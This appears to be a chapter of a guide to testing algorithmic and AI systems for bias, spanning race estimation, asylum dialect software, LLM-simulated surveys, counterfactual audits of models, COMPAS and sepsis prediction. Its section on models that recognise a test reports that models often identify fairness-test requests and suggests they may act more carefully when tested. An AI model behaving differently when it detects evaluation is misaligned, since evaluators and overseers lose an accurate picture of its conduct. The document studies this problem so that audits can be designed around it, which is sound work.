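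An 80 per cent cut-off also missed more than three-quarters of Black borrowers when Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, tested BISG on mortgage borrowers who had stated their race. A trade association for lenders paid for the study, but the result is plausible because many Black Americans have surnames that are also common among White people.

These errors have financial consequences. In 2013 American regulators used BISG estimates to allege that Ally, a large car lender, had charged minority borrowers more. Ally agreed to pay $80 million in compensation and $18 million in penalties. Because there was no record of borrowers' race, the estimates also affected who could receive the money.

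Without such estimates, though, some disparities would stay hidden. Americans do not report their race on tax returns, so Elzayn and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated it with a version of BISG that includes first names. They found that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The lower figure comes from a method likely to understate the gap and the higher from one likely to overstate it, so the gap is large under either method. A 75 per cent estimate of one person's race would be a much weaker basis for a decision about that person.

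### Recognising origin from speech

Since 2017, Germany's asylum office has used software to identify the dialects of applicants, mainly those without valid papers. An applicant describes a picture aloud for a minute or two. The software compares the recording with samples of known dialects and gives a percentage for each, such as 70 per cent Levantine Arabic. The result goes into the applicant's file, and the interviewing official can compare it with the country the applicant named.

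The German government first put the software's error rate at about 20 per cent, then at about 15 per cent by late 2018. Even at the lower rate, most of the software's alarms can be false. Suppose 2,000 people say they are Syrian and 1,900 of them are telling the truth. If the software is wrong about 15 per cent of each group, it will contradict 285 of the truthful applicants and 85 of the other 100. So 77 per cent of the people it contradicts will be telling the truth.

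The software is also built on the assumption that a dialect reveals a nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories, so even software that recognised the dialect perfectly could not tell a Syrian from a Jordanian. A Syrian Kurd may speak Arabic as a second language, and someone who grew up in a refugee camp abroad may have picked up the local dialect. In 2004 a group of linguists warned, in guidelines on language analysis in asylum cases, that language can show where a person learned to speak but cannot by itself establish their nationality.

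The office describes the result as one piece of evidence among several, and officials can ask follow-up questions about an applicant's home town. But asylum cases often depend on whether the official believes the applicant, and a percentage in the file can cast doubt on the whole account. An applicant who grew up in another country could explain why the software's result contradicts their account, but they have no reason to do so unless they know about the result.

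### Simulating groups with language models

Some researchers and companies now ask language models to answer surveys in place of people. They give a model a description, such as "a 45-year-old Black woman from Ohio who votes Democrat", and record its answer as if a person matching that description had given it. A thousand simulated answers cost very little and take minutes to collect.

In an early study, *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in American election surveys, and its simulated votes closely matched the real ones. But the descriptions included party and ideology, which predict American votes very well.

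In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT rate how warmly people with given characteristics felt about various social groups. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the ratings varied too little. When the researchers estimated how characteristics such as age and race related to these feelings, 48 per cent of the estimates differed significantly from those in the real survey. About a third of these were in the opposite direction. The results also changed with the wording of the request and when the researchers repeated the same request a few months later.

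The model's answers are too uniform because it is given only the labels. Suppose 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support a policy. A model that always gives the most likely answer will report 100 per cent support in the first group and none in the second, turning a 20-point gap into a 100-point one. Random variation in the model's answers reduces this effect, but training on people's ratings may increase it because such training tends to reward one accepted answer.

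More detail about each person seems to make simulations of them more accurate, although the evidence is mixed. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews. The simulated people matched the real people's survey answers 85 per cent as well as the real people matched their own answers two weeks later. When the model had only demographic facts, the figure was about 70 per cent. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, ran 19 studies and found that simulations built from rich personal data were right 75 per cent of the time, no better than those built from demographics alone. The personal data did help the simulations capture differences between people, but the correlation with real answers was still only about 0.2.

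Newer models still make groups too uniform, at least in some situations. In the November 2026 audit by Alexander and colleagues, GPT-5.4 played 20 characters from each group, all with their own names, backgrounds and preferences. In 48.6 per cent of the 506 scenarios, every character in at least one group made the same choice. For example, only a quarter of the very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The scenarios were deliberately selected, so such unanimity is probably rarer elsewhere. When the researchers repeated 306 scenarios with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in the same order as with GPT-5.4 more than 90 per cent of the time.

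Such uniformity can also mislead policymakers. A city that tests its services on simulated residents might cut online outreach to conservatives because the model made every simulated conservative prefer paper.

To test whether ordinary people could pick out the cases that most needed attention, the audit's researchers also showed 500 American adults pairs of cases and asked which one should be reviewed first. People who saw the same pair agreed only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Across all 8,010 choices, however, participants tended to give priority to decisions with serious consequences and to cases in which a whole group had acted alike. The size of the difference between groups mattered only for political views.

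Participants' written explanations showed a weakness in this kind of check, which is that people often passed over a difference because it seemed realistic to them. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. The name-tag case ranked 276th out of 306, although all the non-binary characters had behaved identically. Alexander and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how much answers vary within each group, and advise developers not to rely only on a crowd's judgement of realism when adjusting simulations.

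## How do testers change one detail and see whether the answer moves?

A counterfactual test changes one detail of a case, holds the rest fixed and checks whether the output changes. Economists ran such tests on employers before anyone ran them on AI. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They gave some résumés a name common among White Americans, such as Emily or Greg, and others a name common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha or Jamal. Employers called back just under 10 per cent of the applicants with White names and about 6.5 per cent of those with Black names. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so the quality of the résumés could not explain the gap.

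An employer might notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so résumé studies compare averages over many employers. A language model normally starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so a tester can give it both versions of every case. But the model may also change its answer when the case stays the same, and much of the procedure deals with this.

### The procedure

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's triage advice depends on the patient's sex. A careful test has eight steps:

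1. Choose real cases from the hospital's own records, including borderline ones, and leave out those where sex matters medically.
2. Choose the cue that will signal the patient's sex, such as the word "woman" or a first name.
3. Write the versions of each case so that they differ only in that cue.
4. Run every version several times, in random order and with the settings that the hospital will use.
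5. Measure the noise floor by comparing answers to the same version.
6. Compare the flip rate between versions with the noise floor, and count the flips in each direction.
7. Correct for the number of comparisons.
8. Report the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

Badly chosen cases can hide a bias. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Young and Matthews asked four models to rate patients' pain, and each case included the patient's own rating. Two models copied that rating every time, and the other two copied it in most runs. Copied ratings can't show whether a model is biased, so Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings before the main test.

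If a second detail also changes by accident, the test can produce a false finding. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a small side test to see whether rewording the question changed how models rated job applicants. Under one wording, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black names were on weaker applications, and the wording made almost no difference once the researchers compared the same applications.

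The correction in step 7 is needed because a comparison where there is no real difference still has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant at the usual threshold. A tester who makes 36 such comparisons should expect about two false alarms. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here lowers it from 5 per cent to about 0.14 per cent. Less strict methods limit the share of false alarms among the differences the tester reports.

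### How often does a model disagree with itself?

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, gave a model 16 invented medical cases ten times each, without changing anything. When they compared every pair of runs of the same case, the model's yes-or-no decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons. The rate was 2.2 per cent for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Most decisions never changed, so the variation came mainly from a minority of contested ones.

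Across six models, the overall noise floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted it. A tester therefore can't use a noise floor from someone else's study, and needs to measure a separate one for each decision.

Some testers try to reduce random variation in a model's answers by setting its "temperature" to zero, which makes it pick the most probable next fragment of text every time. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a test that did this. The setting does not always work. When Bellibatlu and colleagues tried it, three of four models on their own computer became perfectly consistent, but a model reached through an online service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 per cent of comparisons.

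Temperature zero can also misrepresent a system that normally runs with some randomness. Suppose a cue lowers the chance of an "urgent" answer from 51 to 49 per cent. At temperature zero, the model gives whichever answer is likelier, so its answer would change every time. If another cue lowered the chance from 90 to 60 per cent, the answer would never change, even though this effect is much larger.

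### A worked example

Suppose the hospital compares 400 pairs of answers in which the patient's sex differs, and 400 pairs in which nothing differs. The answer changes in 12 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second. The 4-point excess looks like an effect of sex, but its margin of error is

*1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 400) = 0.041*

or about 4.1 points. The true excess could be anything from just below zero to about 8 points, so the result proves nothing. With 1,600 pairs of each kind, the margin falls to about 2.1 points, and the same excess would be good evidence that the patient's sex affects the answer.

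The hospital can also work out in advance how large an excess its test could detect. The test has an 80 per cent chance of finding a true excess about 1.4 times the margin of error, which is 5.9 points with 400 pairs and 3 points with 1,600. A hospital that ran the 400-pair test and found no excess could not rule out one of 3 points.

This calculation treats every pair as separate evidence. Twenty cases with 20 pairs each also make 400 pairs, but the real margin may be much wider because there are only 20 separate cases. One part of the pain study had six cases. Even if the answers had moved in the same direction in all six, chance would produce that result 2 times in 64, or about 3 per cent of the time. That is too often for the result to be statistically significant after correcting for seven comparisons, and repeating the same six cases would not have helped.

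### Counting flips by direction

Testers also need to check the direction of the flips, because a flip rate above the noise floor doesn't show that anyone is worse off. With 1,600 pairs and a 12 per cent flip rate, the hospital has 192 flips. If the woman gets the lower urgency rating in 96 of them and the man in the other 96, the model is unstable but does not put women at an overall disadvantage. If the direction of each flip were random, the woman would usually get the lower rating in between 82 and 110 of them. A count of 130 would therefore be strong evidence of a disadvantage.

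An even split can also hide two biases that cancel out. A model might underrate women's chest pain and overrate their headaches, so the hospital should count separately for each common complaint.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found that a high flip rate and a disadvantage for women do not always go together. They gave five models 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on real records, changing the patient's sex and first name within each pair. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate, changing its urgency rating in 43.8 per cent of pairs, but it rated the woman as less urgent almost as often as the man (92 cases for every 100). DeepSeek-V3.1 had a lower flip rate, but it underrated women 2.15 times as often as men. A hospital that chose between these two models by flip rate alone would have picked the one that was worse for women.

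Flip rates are also a poor way to find small biases. Suppose a model calls a case urgent in 50 per cent of runs when the patient is a man and 40 per cent when the patient is a woman:

| Two runs compared | How often the answers differ |
|---|---|
| Man and man | 50% |
| Woman and woman | 48% |
| Man and woman | 50% |

*Expected disagreement when the chance of an "urgent" answer is 50 per cent for a man and 40 per cent for a woman.*

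The average noise floor is 49 per cent, and a 10-point disadvantage raises the flip rate only one point above it. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the general rule that, for a yes-or-no decision, the flip rate is expected to exceed the average noise floor by the square of the difference in probability. Here that is 0.1 squared, or 0.01.

The hospital would need about 39,000 pairs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that one-point difference. By comparing the share of "urgent" answers for men and women, it could find the 10-point gap with 400 runs of each version, because the margin of error would be about 7 points. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

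### Choosing the cue

A tester can signal a person's race with a stated label, a name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. Many studies use only one of these cues and treat it as a test of race in general. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared all four by sending three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users did better. The direction of the gap found with a single cue differed from that found with the majority of cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

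One reason is that models don't always connect a cue with a group:

| Cue for a Black user | How often GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black | What else the cue can change |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.3% | Little, but it can make the test obvious |
| First name | 8.6–35.6%, depending on the list of names | Apparent age and social class |
| Dialect | 9.7% | Grammar and formality |
| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Topic and length |

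*Inference rates from Tonneau and colleagues.*

A test that uses only names may therefore find no gap because the model did not infer anyone's race from them. A model's answers can also differ by dialect without it inferring race. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, but it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It may have reacted to the grammar alone, although someone who writes that way would still get different advice.

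Cues can also affect the answer in combination. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Gemini-3-Flash underrated women more often than men when testers changed both the name and the stated sex, but not when they changed only the stated sex.

Testing with only one name per group can also mislead. In the pain study, one model seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews had used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported the model's response to one name as a racial difference.

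The best cue to test is usually the one that will appear in the system's real inputs. A hospital whose records state the patient's sex should test that label. A legal advice service that receives client emails should test names and dialects, with several examples of each.

### Hiring, lending and triage

The format of the question can also affect the result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge invented appeals for charitable aid. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some of the same groups when they ranked appeals side by side. When the models divided $10,000 among several applicants, the gap between racial groups was $36 if the appeals differed only in the applicants' names, and $121 if the appeals also told different stories, which made the test harder to spot.

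Vohra and Ravikiran checked whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each field, they presented 12 profiles under 40 different names each. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applicants at a time.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants). None of the 36 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the models shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher, about half the advantage that Lukk found in charitable aid.

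Finding no difference can mean that the models are fair or that the test is too weak, so Vohra and Ravikiran measured how sensitive their test was. They planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis found them. The analysis recovered 96 per cent of the largest planted disparity and 76 per cent of a disparity half that size. For disparities a fifth or a tenth of the largest, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

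Vohra and Ravikiran also calculated equivalence bounds. In this method, a researcher chooses a difference large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule out one that large. They used the gaps Lukk had reported, which were 0.090 points in ratings and 0.067 places in rankings. In hiring, their data ruled out a rating gap above 0.084 points and a ranking penalty above 0.052 places. The ranking bound depends on extra rankings they collected after seeing the first results.

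In the lending and triage rankings, the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so it could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's. The study therefore gives good evidence against a racial penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

### List position

In the same study, applicants listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, or about one place in every nine rankings. This was nearly twice the largest demographic effect on rankings, although the difference could be due to chance.

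The order of the answer options affects some models much more than others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, tested 12 models that had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Swapping two of the options changed between 0 and 72.6 per cent of the answers, depending on the model and the topic. Running the same questions again changed only about 0.5 per cent.

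In another test, the researchers showed the models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered yes almost every time, so it seemed to identify the stereotypical sentence perfectly when that sentence came first and almost never when it came second. A tester who used only one order could have reported either result. Running every comparison in both orders reveals this bias toward yes, and averaging the two results removes most of it.

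### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a fairness test may behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the five models the requests they had received earlier and asked what each one was for. When the four applications in a ranking were identical apart from the names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. When the researchers offered that description as one of several possible answers, the models chose it every time.

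The models also ranked those four applicants as equal in every case. They did the same with otherwise identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal ranks are not good evidence of a hidden preference. The researchers had allowed ties, and a tie is a sensible answer when the applications are the same. A comparison this transparent is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat applicants whose qualifications differ.

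To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the models four applications of different quality and rotated the names among them, so that each racial group appeared equally often on strong and weak applications. When the models described the request in their own words, only 2 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a fairness test. When they chose from a list of answers that included "a test of fairness", they chose it 70 per cent of the time, but they also chose it 74 per cent of the time for similar rankings with no racial contrast. Offering that answer seems to have prompted the models to choose it. Tests that show one application at a time are also hard for models to recognise, since none of their own descriptions of those requests mentioned fairness.

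### Pain relief

Doctors in the United States have tended to give patients from racial minorities less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical writing could repeat this. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons before answering. They used six emergency cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, an existing set written by a clinical expert. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman from each of four racial groups, indicated by a label in some runs and a name in others. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided about opioids.

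The researchers made 1,386 comparisons with the White male patient. None of the differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the whole study. Six remained significant after a less strict correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The evidence that differences were small is strongest for the pain ratings. In the Q-Pain cases, the data showed that 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point.

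The opioid result rules out much less. With the six emergency cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. The Q-Pain cases narrowed this, but differences of up to about 16 points were still possible. Even a 10-point gap would mean that one patient in ten missed out on an opioid because of race or sex.

The Q-Pain cases may also have been too easy to reveal a bias. In 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them, the models offered the White man an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time. The expert recommended a low-dose opioid in all 50 cases, so the test did not include cases where a doctor should refuse one, which is where unfair suspicion of a patient might matter most.

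The choice of model made a much larger difference. When the case described the patient as a White man, the share of responses recommending the high dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across configurations. Even two copies of the same model, Gemma 3 12B, differed by about 25 percentage points. One was compressed and ran on the researchers' computer, while the other ran at higher numerical precision through an online service. Their software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear. A hospital that changes any of these settings should repeat the test.

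### Why did earlier tests find more bias?

The results differ partly because many earlier tests changed different details. Omar and colleagues found their largest effect on mental-health assessments for homeless patients, and neither of the two 2026 audits that found no surviving difference varied housing or income. The audits suggest that stated race and names have little effect in the tasks they covered, but they don't contradict the finding about homelessness.

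The choice of outcome also affects whether bias shows up. In the Q-Pain test, the medical facts of the case explained between 79 and 99 per cent of the variation in each configuration's pain ratings, leaving little for other details to explain. As in the police dispatch audit, bias may appear mainly where the facts leave more to judgement.

Newer models may also be less biased. Young and Matthews note that Q-Pain reported differences in treatment between groups for GPT-2 and GPT-3. Current models showed no surviving disadvantage for minority patients on the same cases. This is better evidence of improvement than comparing unrelated studies, although the question format and statistical methods also changed.

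The improvement is not universal, because DeepSeek-V3.1 still underrated women in *EQUITRIAGE*. The direction of the difference can also vary between models. In an early version of their triage study, *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) found a significant sex difference in 4 of 11 combinations of model and prompt, and in all four the models rated women as more urgent than men on average.

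Noise explains some high flip rates, but it can't easily explain a large and consistent difference in one direction, such as a model underrating women twice as often as men across thousands of cases. In *EQUITRIAGE*'s noise check, Gemini-3-Flash changed only 0.4 per cent of its answers on a repeat run, compared with 11.7 per cent when the patient's name and sex changed.

The effect of question format is harder to assess. Lukk cites a study by Nghiem and colleagues in which two models preferred women when choosing among job candidates but suggested lower salaries for women when judging candidates one at a time. Yet in other studies where models judged candidates one at a time, the results differed on which groups the models favoured, so format can't be the whole explanation. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's charity appeals to their own five models, the differences were in the same directions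 as Lukk's, although they could have been due to chance. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the appeals.

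## How do testers compare errors across groups and places?

A counterfactual test can show that a model's advice depends on a patient's sex, but not which answer was right. To find that out, a tester compares the model's predictions with known outcomes from past cases and counts the errors separately for each group or hospital.

### Four measures

In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica did this for COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a flag:

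| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flag, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| No flag, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| No flag, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

Testers can calculate three of the usual measures directly from these counts. The false positive rate for Black defendants, for example, is 805 ÷ (805 + 990), or 45 per cent.

| Measure | What it answers | Black | White |
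|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of those with a new arrest, how many had a flag? | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | Of those with no new arrest, how many had a flag? | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | Of those with a flag, how many had a new arrest? | 63% | 59% |

The fourth measure is calibration, which covers every score instead of a single cut-off. If a tool gives probabilities, 20 per cent of the people in each group who are scored at 20 per cent should have the outcome. COMPAS gives ranks, so testers instead check whether Black and White defendants with the same score were rearrested equally often.

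### Why both sides were right about COMPAS

ProPublica stressed the false positive rate. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been flagged. Northpointe replied that flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged White defendants had a new arrest. Outside researchers who compared Black and White defendants with the same score also found broadly similar rates of new arrests. The two sides agreed on the counts, but ProPublica divided by the number of people with no new arrest, while Northpointe divided by the number flagged.

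A tool can rarely satisfy both sides, for a reason that takes only a little algebra. The share of a group that the tool flags correctly is the base rate (the share who have the outcome) times the sensitivity. If the predictive value is 60 per cent, there are 40 false flags for every 60 correct ones, so multiplying by 40 ÷ 60 gives the share with false flags. Dividing that by the share of the group without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

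*False positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × sensitivity*

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and sensitivity, their false positive rates must differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this result in 2017, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated scores. In Broward County, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants.

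In a hypothetical example, a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 will reoffend, and in group B 400 will. The tool has a sensitivity and a predictive value of 60 per cent in both groups. In group A it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In group B it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160 of 600, a rate of 27 per cent. To lower group A's rate to 27 per cent with the same predictive value, the tool would have to flag fewer people there. Its sensitivity in that group would fall to 40 per cent, and it would miss 300 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 200.

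The conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the tool produces no false positives, but better prediction shrinks it. If sensitivity and predictive value were both 90 per cent, the false positive rates in the example would be 10 and 7 per cent.

An organisation therefore has to decide which difference it is least willing to accept, and that depends largely on what a flag leads to. If a flag can lead to jail, the people with most to lose are those who would have stayed out of trouble, which is a reason to compare false positive rates. Sensitivity matters more when a flag brings a nurse's visit, because sick patients who aren't flagged have the most to lose. Predictive value matters to the staff who act on flags, because they will misjudge people if a flag means different things for different groups.

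Using a separate cut-off for each race could equalise the false positive rates. But a judge might then jail one defendant and release another with the same score because they are of different races, which American law would rarely allow. A court can also change what a flag triggers, for example by texting the defendant a reminder of the court date, which does little harm to someone who would have come anyway.

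None of this makes ProPublica's finding harmless, since differences in policing may explain part of the gap in arrest rates.

### The Epic sepsis model

Base rates also differ between places, as do patients, laboratories and record-keeping. Hospitals therefore need local validation, which means measuring a system's accuracy on cases from the hospital where it will be used. The best-documented example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours.

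Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record-keeping software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model rescores each patient every few minutes. Its accuracy is usually reported as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Epic's fact sheet listed 76 to 83 per cent, but University of Michigan researchers found only 63 per cent in nearly 40,000 hospital stays (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2021).

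In the Michigan data, the model flagged about 181 of every 1,000 hospital stays. Only 22 of the flagged patients had sepsis, and the model missed another 44 patients with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the 22. Only about five of the 22 had not received antibiotics promptly, and an alert could have helped those patients most.

Epic had not miscalculated, but it had defined sepsis by billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers criticized this definition as imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a model can look accurate by reflecting that suspicion. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after doctors had intervened.

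Later studies suggest that this single hospital's result was typical. According to TechTarget, a review of 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUROC of 65 per cent for the sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results ranging from 47 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, to 83 per cent. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

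Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two of the changes: each hospital trains the model on its own records, and the training uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems:

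| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 82% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

*Results for the second version, from Wong and colleagues. Scores run from 0 to 100.*

This time the developer's figures, 83 to 86 per cent, were close to what outsiders found. The strongest argument for local validation is that hospitals needed different cut-offs. Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60 per cent of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's cut-off of 37. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet four in five of its flags were false because so few of its patients had sepsis.

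At Michigan, the second version would flag about 189 of every 1,000 patients. Of those flagged, 25 would have sepsis, and the system would miss another 16 patients who had it. The 2021 study covered different patients and defined sepsis differently, so its counts aren't directly comparable. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on their own study's patients. When both versions caught 60 per cent of cases, 7 to 14 per cent of the first version's flags were correct, compared with 13 to 26 per cent of the second's. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

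The second version has weaknesses that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The result also depends on how testers count cases. Michigan's AUROC of 82 per cent treats a whole stay as one case. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC fell to 75 per cent. The second figure is more useful to a nurse who responds to individual alerts. Staff at the four systems would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

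### Running a silent trial

Wong and colleagues collected their data after the second version had gone live, and its alerts may have affected the results. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, and the alert looks correct. Recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which suggests the effect was small.

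A silent trial avoids this problem by running the system on live cases without showing its output to those who decide. A hospital could do it in six steps:

1. Write down the outcome, the cut-off and the results that would stop the launch.
2. Connect the system to live records, so that it meets the same late and missing test results as it would in use.
3. Store every score with the time, and hide it from the staff who treat the patients.
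4. Wait for the outcomes, and have doctors who have not seen the scores check a sample of the records.
5. Count the alerts that staff would have received, the cases the system would have missed and the cases that staff had already recognised, separately for each ward and patient group.
6. Launch the system, change it or drop it. After a change, repeat the trial on new patients.

The trial has to last long enough to include a useful number of cases. At Michigan's sepsis rate, a hospital needs about 2,400 patients to see 100 cases.

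The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto ran a silent trial, in which predictions are not used in treatment, of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney has an obstruction. Jethro Kwong and colleagues reported in 2022 that the model's AUROC fell from 90 per cent in development to 50 per cent in the trial, no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUROC was 85 to 91 per cent in two further sets of silent-trial patients.

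At the four health systems in the Epic study, the first version kept calculating scores in the background after the second took over the alerts. Its AUROC ranged from 65 to 84 per cent, below the second version's at every site. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts for patient care. The comparison may slightly favour the second version, since only its alerts could influence what doctors ordered.

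A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a system, and an accurate alert does no good if nurses ignore it. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new version saved lives.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's bias audits

Employers seldom learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, an example of the selective labels problem. Tests of hiring tools therefore often compare the share of each group that is selected, without measuring who was qualified. The traditional American standard is the four-fifths rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that a procedure puts a group at a disadvantage.

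Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 White applicants (30 per cent) and 88 of 400 Black applicants (22 per cent). The impact ratio is 22 ÷ 30, or 0.73, which is below 0.8 and would call for a closer look. A ratio this low does not prove discrimination, because the groups' qualifications may differ. A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule it out either. If a tool advances 95 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.84, but the second group is rejected four times as often.

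The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, voted on 8 December 2026 to rescind the four-fifths rule and the Uniform Guidelines, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Employers can still be liable for selection methods that put a group at a disadvantage. Other agencies can also keep applying the guidelines, according to the EEOC's description of the plan, quoted by the National Law Review.

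New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to calculate these ratios but sets no minimum. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit covers sex, race and combinations of the two. For tools that give scores, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top-scoring tenth could therefore publish equal ratios while interviewing hardly anyone from one group.

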